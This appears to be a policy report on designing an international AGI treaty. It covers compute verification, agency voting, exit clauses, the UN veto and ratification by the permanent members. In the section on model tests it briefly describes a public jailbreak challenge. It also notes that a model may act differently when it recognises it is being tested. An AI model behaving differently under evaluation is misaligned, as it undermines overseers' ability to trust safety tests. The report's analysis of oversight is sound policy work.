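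| Chips | Whether declared chips are where the owner says | What they are computing, or where undeclared chips are | The size and location of a country's computing capacity |
| Data centres | How many chips are on site and whether they are running | What happens between visits | Layout, security and military customers |
| Training runs | Whether a developer's account fits the records | Training at an undeclared site | Code, data and training methods |
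| Model tests | That a model can do something dangerous | That it cannot | The model itself, and any classified test questions |

New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the special memory those processors need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to an approved data centre.

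They could also check a chip's location remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes measuring how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Unlike site visits, this method is not invasive, but it is new and less well established.

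Site visits need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as feasible now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. A developer could run a forbidden job the day after the inspectors left.

Inspectors need records of what the chips did between visits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a time-stamped "hash" of all data entering or leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. If inspectors asked, the operator would have to show that its declared jobs match the recorded traffic. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work, or compare the power the chips used with the power that work should have needed.

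Some rules would require closer inspection. If a treaty limited the use of AI-generated training data, for example, inspectors would have to examine the data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests running software that detects AI-written text, but acknowledges that it may be hard to define which improvements in data an agreement forbids.

Tests are good at finding dangers in a model but cannot prove that it is safe. Finke describes a 2025 experiment in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers to ten test questions. Nobody succeeded on all ten, but when the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded on every question within five days. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

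### Hidden data centres and stolen secrets

All these checks on declared sites fail if a country has a secret site. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and concluded that verification would fail first at finding hidden capacity. Satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 of these chips could perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, in about a month.

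Many chips are already hard to locate. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and matched 15% of them to specific data centres, though it was looking only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million to an owner. Of the rest, it attributed 1.1 million to China, without naming the companies, and 3.4 million to a mix of small and unknown owners. Governments with intelligence agencies could trace more, but 100,000 missing chips would fill ten sites of 10,000 chips each, the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect.

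People may be the best source of information about hidden sites. Baker and colleagues found that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with little preparation, although their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Few may come forward in a country that punishes dissent.

Verification could also do harm. A trained model is a set of files, so a thief with the right access could copy in hours what a company spent billions of dollars to make. An enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets. Baker and colleagues think that monitoring devices on or next to the chips could eventually confirm compliance without revealing models, data or code, but many of these devices do not exist yet. Until engineers have built them and tested them against attack, a determined state could probably get around them. Each side would also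 have to trust that the other had not hidden a back door in the equipment.

With current technology, inspectors could monitor large, declared data centres reasonably well if governments let them in. They could not rule out a hidden project of moderate size or promise that no secrets would leak.

In September 2026, Finland and Norway led 22 countries in calling for compulsory testing of the most advanced AI before release, and raised the idea of an oversight body like the IAEA (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). The United States, China and the United Kingdom did not sign.

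### Sharing benefits and computing power

Many developing countries care more about access to AI than about limits on it. In the Second Committee, Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating, using and governing AI. According to Mills, a UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 of the 193 member states, most of them in the Global South, had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives.

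The weakest treaty language on this point would promise training and technical advice. A stronger version would set up a fund, as the same advisory body recommended, or guarantee poorer countries a share of computing power. The strongest would require rich countries to transfer chips, models and know-how. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization to help developing countries, and in October 2026 it called for more open-source cooperation. Russia's draft supports technology transfer. Chumakov accused some opponents of resisting priority for developing countries, but they gave different reasons in the committee.

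Broad access conflicts with control, because once a developer publishes a powerful model for anyone to download, no inspector can track all the copies. Letting poorer countries use models over the internet would keep the safeguards in place, but the supplier could cut them off at any time. Governments that want digital sovereignty are unlikely to accept remote access as their share.

States have more room to bargain over chips, because owners can let others monitor them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. An AGI treaty could similarly allow chip sales only to countries that agreed to monitoring. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, and Baker and colleagues suggest that checks on how buyers use chips could replace some country-wide bans. China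 might find such an offer attractive, but American officials would have to trust the checks.

The dispute over the WHO pandemic annex suggests that developing countries would want these terms in the treaty itself rather than in a later annex. That would lengthen the negotiations.

### How the treaty would bind private developers

A treaty binds companies only through governments, so its drafters would have to decide how much responsibility each government has for its companies. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, a strict model, makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires them to authorise and continually supervise those activities. Under a similar rule for AGI, the United States would be internationally responsible for what OpenAI or Anthropic did.

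The Council of Europe's AI convention is looser. Each party must address the risks from private companies, but may choose whether to apply the convention's duties to them directly or take "other appropriate measures". Negotiators included this choice partly to keep the United States' support. The United States signed in September 2024 (though Mills says otherwise) but has not ratified.

Researchers' proposals tend to regulate machines more than companies. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a register of chip locations, and four would have an authority approve large training runs in advance. Only two would license developers or users. Licences would also let a government set conditions on staff, security and safety tests, though registering chips may seem less intrusive.

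The treaty would have to settle which country is responsible when a company has its headquarters in one country, its data centre in another and its users in many more. The EU applies its AI Act to systems used in its territory wherever their developers are based, with fines of up to 7% of global revenue for the worst breaches. Developers could face many sets of rules if every party did the same, but they could move somewhere more lenient if only their home country regulated them.

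Companies may be divided. Baker and colleagues list cases in which leading AI developers fell short of their own safety promises, which is an argument for binding law. Finke reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they would prefer slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. A company that fears losing to less careful rivals might welcome rules that bind every company.

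Governments could avoid the problem by creating one international project to develop the most advanced AI and keeping limits on everyone else. Finke thinks this could ease the race between companies, but notes that the project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become more powerful than some of its founding states.

### Voting and funding in a new body

Developing countries would probably want one vote per state in an AGI agency, since they are the majority. Countries with large AI industries would want more influence, because the agency's decisions would mostly affect their companies. Existing institutions offer several compromises:

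- The IAEA's 35-member board reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, but each member has one vote.
- The International Monetary Fund weights votes mainly by economic size. The United States has over 16% of them, enough to block decisions that need 85%.
- Under the Montreal Protocol, parties can tighten limits on some chemicals by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others.

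The Montreal rule may suit AGI best, because neither developed nor developing countries can impose their wishes on the other group. A majority of developed countries could still outvote the United States, and China might dispute which group it belonged to.

Some researchers have suggested a much more radical arrangement, in which each party holds a digital key to the others' AI infrastructure and can veto its operation by withholding the key. Finke does not assume that states would agree to this. Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no single government can misuse the system.

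States could disagree about whether to fund the agency through compulsory contributions, voluntary gifts or a charge on the industry. The United States pays 22% of the UN's regular budget and China about 20%, so a similar scale would make the agency depend on the two countries it most needed to inspect. Voluntary funding would give donors even more influence. A yearly charge of $25 on each of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count would raise about $505 million, roughly as much as the IAEA's regular budget, but collecting it would require the cooperation of the countries where the chips are.

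Poorer countries would also need help to take part. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because no funding had been secured for developing countries to participate fully in the next Global Dialogue.

### Duration and exit

States would want to know how long the limits would last and how they could leave the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, parties generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that does not mention withdrawal, unless they intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it (Article 56). The parties can end the treaty if they all agree (Article 54). One party can rarely leave by claiming that circumstances have changed, because the change must be unforeseen and radical, and must affect an essential reason for joining (Article 62).

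In a July 2026 paper, Finke examines exit from an agreement that caps the computing power used to train AI, much like the agreement in a 2025 draft treaty against premature superintelligence. He assumes that NATO's members and China have joined. Computing power is only a rough measure of danger, and safety research may make larger systems acceptable, so the parties need a way to raise the cap. Finke looked for precedents in eight treaties and found that none specified when its purpose would be achieved and the treaty would end. Their exit provisions mostly dealt with states that wanted to leave early.

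The arms treaties among them had varied results:

| Treaty | Duration | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then made permanent | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003; many states reject it |
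| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | No party has left |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; expired in 2026 |

All of these treaties except the naval treaty let a state leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its "supreme interests". In practice, the state decides for itself whether that has happened. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it wanted defences against terrorists and hostile states, although Russia had not attacked the United States or broken the treaty.

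Finke judged each way of relaxing the cap by how well it would track the real danger, how easily parties could verify it, how much sovereignty it would leave them and whether it had worked before. A fixed expiry date is clear and familiar, but developers who expected the cap to lapse could prepare to race ahead as soon as it did. Parties could instead wait for a period without AI accidents, but calm under the cap would not show that development without it was safe, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might not accept its verdict.

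The paper recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This would let the parties act before they knew exactly what "safe" meant. But the agreement would end unless they decided otherwise, so a government that wanted to end the cap could reject every proposal and wait. Finke suggests that a chosen group of parties could decide instead if unanimity looked unlikely, which would raise the question of who belonged to it.

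Any party could also leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to catch up, the members would have time to respond before it finished building a data centre. About 28% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods. Finke would omit this withdrawal clause if no outside country could build advanced AI.

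Countries that feared that a rival was secretly developing AGI would probably insist that withdrawal from the treaty be easy, while those that feared AGI itself would want it to be difficult. Research on agreements with expiry dates suggests that a short first term might be easier to negotiate. Whatever the notice period, the treaty would depend heavily on both the United States and China remaining parties, because if one left, the other would have little reason to keep its own AI industry under the cap.

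## Can a permanent member veto the treaty or the new body?

No permanent member can veto an AGI treaty or a new agency unless the treaty itself gives it that power. The veto applies only in the Security Council, and the Council does not have to approve a mandate, a treaty text or a treaty's entry into force. But a permanent member could veto UN sanctions for breaking the treaty, even if it had broken the treaty itself.

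### Where the veto applies

Under Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, a Security Council decision needs nine of fifteen votes. Except on procedural matters, those votes must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision, but a vote against defeats it. In the General Assembly, Article 18 gives every member one vote, and no member has a veto.

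| Decision | Who takes it | Can one permanent member block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate for negotiations | General Assembly | No |
| Adoption of the text | Negotiating committee, conference or Assembly | Only under a consensus rule, as any other state could |
| Entry into force | The states that ratify | Only if the treaty requires its ratification |
| A body created by resolution | General Assembly | No |
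| A new principal organ of the UN | All UN members, by amending the Charter | Yes |
| UN sanctions for a breach | Security Council | Yes |

The treaty banning nuclear weapons entered into force in January 2021, even though all five permanent members, which have nuclear weapons, stayed away from the 2017 negotiations. None of the five has joined.

A procedural objection to an AGI treaty under Article 12 of the Charter would probably fail. Article 12 bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute or situation while the Council is dealing with it, and an opponent of the treaty might argue that the rule applies because the Council has already held meetings on AI. But a general treaty on AGI does not concern a particular dispute, and the Assembly and the Council have worked on the same conflicts in parallel for decades.

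### Proposals that would need a Charter amendment

A permanent member can, however, block an amendment to the UN Charter by not ratifying it. Under Article 108, two-thirds of the General Assembly's members must adopt an amendment and two-thirds of all UN members must ratify it, "including all the permanent members of the Security Council". The UN has 193 members, so an amendment needs 129 ratifications.

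Article 109 provides another route, a conference to review the whole Charter. *Reviving Article 109*, by the world federalist group WFM-IGP, points out that no state can veto the conference. Calling one requires the votes of two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Council. However, all five permanent members would still have to ratify any amendments the conference recommended. The UN has never held such a conference.

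None of the expert panel's four proposals for AGI requires an amendment, because an Assembly resolution or an ordinary treaty would be enough for each. A Charter amendment would be necessary for more ambitious plans:

- to make an AGI council a principal organ of the UN, equal in rank to the Security Council;
- to let a new body bind every UN member, including those that had not joined the treaty, as only the Security Council can now;
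- to abolish the veto over UN sanctions for AGI violations, much as the American Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed for atomic energy.

States have amended the Charter before, though only to change the size of two councils and the related voting numbers. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* lists amendments that took effect in 1965 and 1973. The 1965 changes enlarged the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen. When the General Assembly adopted them in December 1963, France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained. All four had ratified them within 20 months. A permanent member can therefore ratify an amendment it did not initially support, but the enlargement left every veto intact, and an amendment that weakened the veto would be much harder to win.

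### The IAEA Statute

The Charter gives permanent members no veto over treaties, but negotiators can write a similar power into a treaty. They can require particular states to ratify it before it enters into force, or give those states a better position in the new body. The main nuclear treaties did this in different ways.

The IAEA's Statute needed 18 ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. None of these five governments could stop the agency alone, because three would have had to refuse. United Nations treaty records show that the Soviet Union ratified in April 1957 and that the other four deposited their ratifications on 29 July, the day the Statute entered into force.

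The Statute also favors nuclear powers but does not give them a veto. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" for seats on the next board, and adds the most advanced member from any region not represented among the ten. The rule names no country, so a state can gain or lose its place as technology changes. Most board decisions need a simple majority.

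Members can amend the Statute over a great power's objection. An amendment takes effect for everyone once two-thirds of the members voting at the general conference approve it and two-thirds of all members accept it. A member that objects can withdraw. An AGI agency with these rules could reserve seats for the United States and China without giving either a veto.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

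Three of the five permanent members could each have stopped the Non-Proliferation Treaty from entering into force. The treaty needed ratification by its three depositaries, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and by 40 other states. China and France had no such power, and they joined in 1992, 22 years after the treaty entered into force.

The treaty also divides its members into two classes. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the five permanent members qualify. They may keep their weapons while they negotiate on disarmament, and they do not have to accept the inspections required of all other members. Any amendment needs the approval of all five.

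This arrangement brought the most powerful states into the treaty, but other countries resented it, and India has never joined. *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice* (Johnson, 2013) describes how India's political elite objected when members made the treaty permanent in 1995, because they saw it as fixing the special status of just five states, including India's rival China.

An AGI treaty could similarly let states that had already trained very powerful systems keep them, while prohibiting others from building any. The United States and China might like such a clause. France, Russia and the United Kingdom might be among the states prohibited from building these systems, whereas the nuclear treaty let every permanent member keep its weapons. The nuclear negotiators chose a cut-off date that had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in 1968, so no state could hurry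 to qualify. If an AGI treaty set a future date, developers would have a reason to rush to train such systems before then.

### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the strictest condition of the three. It enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it (NPT Briefing Book, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). The annex lists the states that took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament and had nuclear power or research reactors. Johnson, who followed the talks in Geneva, found that Russia, the United Kingdom, Pakistan and Egypt pressed hardest for the rule. It protected each country from having to give up testing while a rival with nuclear technology could still test.

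India objected to the condition and to the lack of a timetable for nuclear disarmament. The Conference's consensus rule let India block the text there, although India is not a permanent member of the Security Council. Australia then took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026). The Assembly could not, however, remove India from the list of 44.

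President Bill Clinton was the first to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, on 24 September 1996, and he sent it to the US Senate a year later. Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* reports that Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, called the treaty a low priority and did not act on it for two years. In September 1999 a Democratic senator threatened to hold up other business unless the Senate debated it. The Republican leader, Trent Lott, was confident he had the votes to defeat the treaty, and he surprised the Democrats by offering a vote within days. They accepted because otherwise there would probably be no vote until 2001.

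Three days of hearings followed. The defence secretary and the country's most senior general supported the treaty, arguing that tests small enough to escape detection would not matter militarily, and that the United States could withdraw if it lost confidence in an important weapon. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, replied that confidence in the arsenal would inevitably decline without testing, and he disliked a ban with no end date. The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories warned that the country was entering "uncharted waters". They later said they were confident they could maintain the weapons without tests if the programme to do so was fully funded.

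By then Clinton knew the treaty would lose and asked for a delay. Sixty-two senators said they preferred one, but changing the timetable required unanimous consent and a few conservatives refused. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 against, which left it 19 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Only four Republicans voted for it.

No president has obtained another Senate vote on the test ban treaty. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively" but never had enough support in the Senate. Donald Trump's first administration declined to resubmit the treaty. Joe Biden supported it but did not push for a vote.

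### Russia's reversal and the treaty today

Russia ratified the nuclear test ban treaty in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. The lower house of its parliament voted 415 to 0 for the revocation and the upper house 156 to 0, and President Vladimir Putin signed the law on 2 November. Kuramitsu (2023) notes in *Russia ‘Deratifies’ Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that no country had previously revoked its ratification of the treaty. The revocation raised the number of ratifications the treaty still needed to enter into force from eight to nine.

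Russia said it withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty to restore balance with the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. The Lieber Institute's *An Assessment of Russia’s Withdrawal from the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2024), by a US Air Force lawyer, rejects this explanation and describes the move as part of a campaign to frighten Western countries out of supporting Ukraine. It adds that the withdrawal changed little in practice. Russia remains a signatory. At the time, it promised to keep running the 30 monitoring stations on its territory and said it would test only if the United States did so first.

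If the treaty had been in force, Russia would have had to give six months' notice to leave and state its reasons under the usual "extraordinary events" clause. Because it was not, Russia only had to pass a law and notify the depositary.

*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the nuclear test ban treaty in July 2026. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in force, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Of the five permanent members, France and the United Kingdom have ratified, while China, Russia and the United States are holding up the treaty. In September 2026 Russia's foreign ministry mainly blamed the United States, according to Sputnik.

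The ban has still had some effect. No country except North Korea is known to have exploded a nuclear device this century, although American officials suspect Russia of very small secret tests. In 2016 all five permanent members jointly declared that a nuclear explosion would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. That restraint now looks weaker. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered the United States to resume testing. His energy secretary denied that the country planned any nuclear explosions, and it had carried out none by late September 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations reports.

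An AGI treaty that was signed but not in force would probably restrain states less than the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has. The nuclear powers had already run more than 2,000 tests by 1996 and had other ways to maintain their weapons, so they gave up much less by stopping tests than AI developers would under an AGI treaty.

### Choosing a condition for AGI

Negotiators of an AGI treaty could choose from several models. The table shows how many states would have to refuse in order to keep each treaty from entering into force.

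| Treaty | Special condition | Refusals needed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | Three of five named states | Three of the five |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three named depositaries | One of the three |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 17 states with a working reactor | Roughly half the states with reactors |
| Nuclear test ban | All 44 named states | One of the 44 |
| Kyoto Protocol | States with 55% of developed countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | A few large emitters together |

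The entry-into-force rule can determine whether a treaty takes effect. If the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had needed ratification by only three of the five permanent members and a modest number of other states, it could have entered into force soon after Russia ratified it in 2000. It would not have bound the United States or China, but inspectors could have visited suspicious sites in the countries that had joined.

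A condition can also describe a group of states without naming them, as the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) does. For AGI, the group might be states with more than a certain amount of computing power. This would probably be easier to negotiate than a list of names, and if the group was large enough, no single country could hold up the treaty.

It is riskier to make a treaty's entry into force depend on countries' shares of something, such as emissions. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by countries responsible for 55% of the emissions that counted under it. The United States accounted for about 36% and Russia for about 17%. When the United States abandoned the protocol in 2001, the remaining countries could not reach 55% without Russia, which waited until November 2004 to ratify. A similar rule based on computing power would give the United States an even stronger position,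 because American companies own most of the world's advanced AI chips. If the treaty needed countries with 55% of the chips, the United States could probably block it alone.

There is a reasonable case for requiring both the United States and China to ratify, since limits on AGI would achieve little without either of them. But each could then demand concessions in return for ratifying, or hold up the treaty for decades because of its domestic politics. Johnson makes this complaint about the test ban, calling it "hostage to the domestic politics of a few".

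One compromise would be to bring the treaty into force in two stages. Duties to report incidents and set up an agency could begin after 40 ratifications from any countries, while limits on building AGI would start only once the United States and China had both joined. The IAEA's Statute also took effect in stages, though on a small scale. The annex that created the agency's preparatory commission took effect on the first day the Statute was open for signature, nine months before the rest. States that have ratified a treaty can also agree to apply it provisionally. Johnson suggested this for the test ban, but the treaty's members have not done it.

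### When a breach goes to the Security Council

Even if an AGI treaty entered into force without any special conditions, a permanent member could still use its veto if a violation came before the Security Council. Under the IAEA Statute, inspectors report violations to the agency's head, who passes the report to the board. The board tells the state to remedy the violation and reports it to all members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. The test ban treaty also allows its members to bring serious cases to the UN.

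States involve the Council because it has powers that no technical agency has. It can order all UN members to cut trade, transport and communications with a country (Article 41 of the Charter) and can authorise force (Article 42). Any permanent member can veto these measures. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from decisions about settling disputes peacefully, so a permanent member accused of secretly training a forbidden system could veto sanctions or force against itself.

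The Council has sometimes worked well. The IAEA reported Iran to it in February 2006, and by December all five permanent members had agreed on sanctions. Syria, a Russian ally, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but in 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks there. Russia later blocked the renewal of the investigation that had blamed the Syrian government for some of the attacks. In March 2024 Russia also ended the work of the UN experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea.

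The problem would be worse for AGI because the two countries most capable of building it both have a veto. Most countries that have broken nuclear or chemical weapons treaties in recent decades were not permanent members, so the Council could at least try to act. If enforcement of an AGI treaty depended on the Council, it would be weakest against the countries whose breaches would be most dangerous. States without a veto, or an ally willing to use one for them, would face penalties that others could escape.

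### Enforcing the treaty without the Council

An AGI treaty could avoid the Security Council by giving its own agency more power. Treaties often do this for inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's executive council votes to stop it. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an inspection would need the support of 30 of the 51 members of its executive council. The chemical weapons rule makes it very hard for a country to protect an ally, but a government with secret laboratories would probably prefer the test ban rule, because it makes inspections easier to block.

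The agency could also impose penalties. The IAEA's members can suspend a persistent violator's rights by a two-thirds vote, and the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention used a similar power in 2021 to suspend Syria's voting rights. In June 2018, after Russia stopped the UN investigation in Syria, they had also voted 82 to 24 to let the convention's own organisation identify who was responsible for attacks. Russia opposed both decisions but remained a party. The suspension was a mild penalty, though, and losing voting rights in an AGI agency would hardly stop a government that thought it was about to build the world's most powerful technology.

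Giving a treaty body stronger independent powers can keep large countries from joining. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court can open some cases without the Security Council's approval, which the United States had argued against during the negotiations. France and the United Kingdom joined the Court, but China, Russia, the United States and India did not. The same countries might stay out of an AGI agency that could order a laboratory to close.

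Trade measures would hurt a state more than losing votes. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave many of them a reason to join. Parties to an AGI treaty could agree to stop selling advanced chips to any state that the agency found in breach. They would not need a Council decision, since each government would use its own export laws. But China might see this as no different from the existing American export controls, and chip-making countries would have to give up sales whenever the agency found a breach. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, is not a UN member and might not be able to join.

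The treaty could let parties take disputes to the International Court of Justice instead. Judges can rule against a permanent member, but if it ignores the ruling, the winning side has to ask the Security Council to enforce it, and the permanent member can veto that request. More governments would join if they could opt out of the Court's jurisdiction, as the first three parties to the Cybercrime Convention did, but the states most likely to face a case could then exempt themselves.

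The Council can also design sanctions so that a veto cannot block them. When it lifted its sanctions on Iran in 2015, it decided that they would return 30 days after a formal complaint unless it passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution. France, Germany and the United Kingdom made such a complaint in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although China and Russia disputed that this was lawful. The Council could set up automatic sanctions for AGI in the same way, but any permanent member could veto the resolution that created them. The five accepted this rule for Iran but would be far less likely to accept one that applied to themselves.

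Letting each party respond to a breach on its own would probably put off the fewest countries. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, if one state's serious breach "radically changes the position of every party", the others may suspend their own obligations. The United States would not need anyone's permission to stop observing limits that China had broken, or the other way round. That threat might deter cheating, but if it failed, both countries would be free to race again.

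## Would the permanent members ratify the treaty?

France and the United Kingdom would probably ratify an AGI treaty that their governments had signed. China and Russia could ratify within months if their leaders wanted to, and otherwise might never do so. The United States is the most likely of the five to sign the treaty but not ratify it, because ratification normally requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Even if the Senate approved the treaty, a later president could probably withdraw from it without the Senate's consent.

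### How each country approves a treaty

In the United Kingdom the government ratifies treaties, and Parliament can only object. Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, ministers must lay a treaty before both Houses for 21 sitting days, which usually takes at least five weeks. They can ratify it if neither House votes against it in that time. According to the UK Parliament's guide *Treaty*, ministers can override the House of Lords by stating their reasons. If the House of Commons objects, such a statement starts another 21 days, in which the Commons can object again.

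The House of Commons did not vote down any treaty in the first fifteen years of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010. The Act does not guarantee MPs a debate, and a PoliticsHome opinion piece, *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties*, calls the UK an international outlier in this respect. New domestic laws are more likely than a Commons vote to delay ratification, because the government would probably need an Act of Parliament before it could license AGI developers or let foreign inspectors into their offices.

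In France the president ratifies treaties, but Article 53 of the constitution requires parliament to pass a law first for several kinds, including treaties that concern international organisations, cost the state money or change its laws. An AGI treaty that created an agency would almost certainly need such a law. Both chambers vote on it, and if they disagree, the government can ask the National Assembly to decide, but may prefer not to. The Senate rejected the EU's trade agreement with Canada in March 2024, five years after the Assembly had narrowly approved it, and the government did not press for another vote.

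If France's Constitutional Council finds that a treaty conflicts with the constitution, France must amend the constitution before ratifying. This happened with the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court. The Council ruled in January 1999, parliament amended the constitution that summer, and France ratified in June 2000. An AGI treaty would overlap with the EU's AI Act, so the EU might have to join as well.

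In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties. It has about 170 members and usually meets every two months. The committee is very unlikely to vote down a treaty, because it does not defy the Communist Party's leaders. If the leaders have doubts, the committee delays ratification, as it has with the nuclear test ban treaty and with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China signed in 1998.

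Russia ratifies important treaties by federal law, which both houses of parliament must pass and the president must sign. Parliament was an obstacle in the 1990s. It held up START II, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States, for more than seven years, then attached conditions that the United States never met, and the treaty never entered into force. Under Vladimir Putin, parliament has followed the president. But Russia amended its constitution in 2020 to forbid carrying out international bodies' decisions that conflict with the constitution, which could give the government a reason to ignore an AGI agency after joining.

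In the United States, the president must send a treaty to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee can hold hearings or take no action. If all 100 senators vote, 67 must approve it. The Senate can attach conditions, and the president makes the final decision to ratify. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2014) notes that the normal rules of debate apply, so supporters may first need 60 votes to end a filibuster. Treaties do not lapse when a new Congress begins, and a labour convention that President Harry Truman submitted in 1949 was still pending more than 70 years later.

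### What the five have joined

The table covers ten well-known treaties. A year on its own is the year the state ratified or otherwise joined. "Signed" with a year means the state signed in that year and has not ratified. The years for China refer to the People's Republic, which took over the country's UN seat in 1971.

| Treaty | China | France | Russia | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
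| Genocide Convention, 1948 | 1983 | 1950 | 1954 | 1970 | 1988 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 1992 | 1992 | 1970 | 1968 | 1970 |
| Law of the Sea Convention, 1982 | 1996 | 1996 | 1997 | 1997 | Never signed |
| Climate convention, 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1994 | 1993 | 1992; leaves in February 2027 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1992 | 1997 | 1995 | 1997 | 1996 | 1997 |
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Signed 1996 | 1998 | 2000; revoked 2023 | 1998 | Signed 1996 |
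| Rome Statute, 1998 | Never signed | 2000 | Signed 2000; renounced 2016 | 2001 | Signed 2000; renounced 2002 |
| Tobacco convention, 2003 | 2005 | 2004 | 2008 | 2004 | Signed 2004 |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | 2020 | 2014 | Never signed | 2014 | Signed 2013; renounced 2019 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 2016 | 2016 | 2019 | 2016 | 2016; left 2020; rejoined 2021; left 2026 |

"Renounced" means a signatory announced it would not ratify. Russia did this for the Rome Statute in November 2016, when Putin ordered the foreign ministry to notify the UN of the decision, as the Ukrainian News Agency reported.

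France and the United Kingdom belong to all ten treaties, China to eight and Russia to seven. The United States belongs to four, and will belong to three when it leaves the climate convention. It has signed another four without ratifying them. An American signature on an AGI treaty would therefore be weak evidence that the United States would ratify it.

All five permanent members currently belong to only four of the treaties. The Genocide Convention set up no agency, the climate convention set no binding limits on emissions, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five keep their nuclear weapons. The fourth, the Chemical Weapons Convention, is the most encouraging precedent for an AGI treaty because it bans a class of weapons and subjects all five to inspections on the same terms as every other member.

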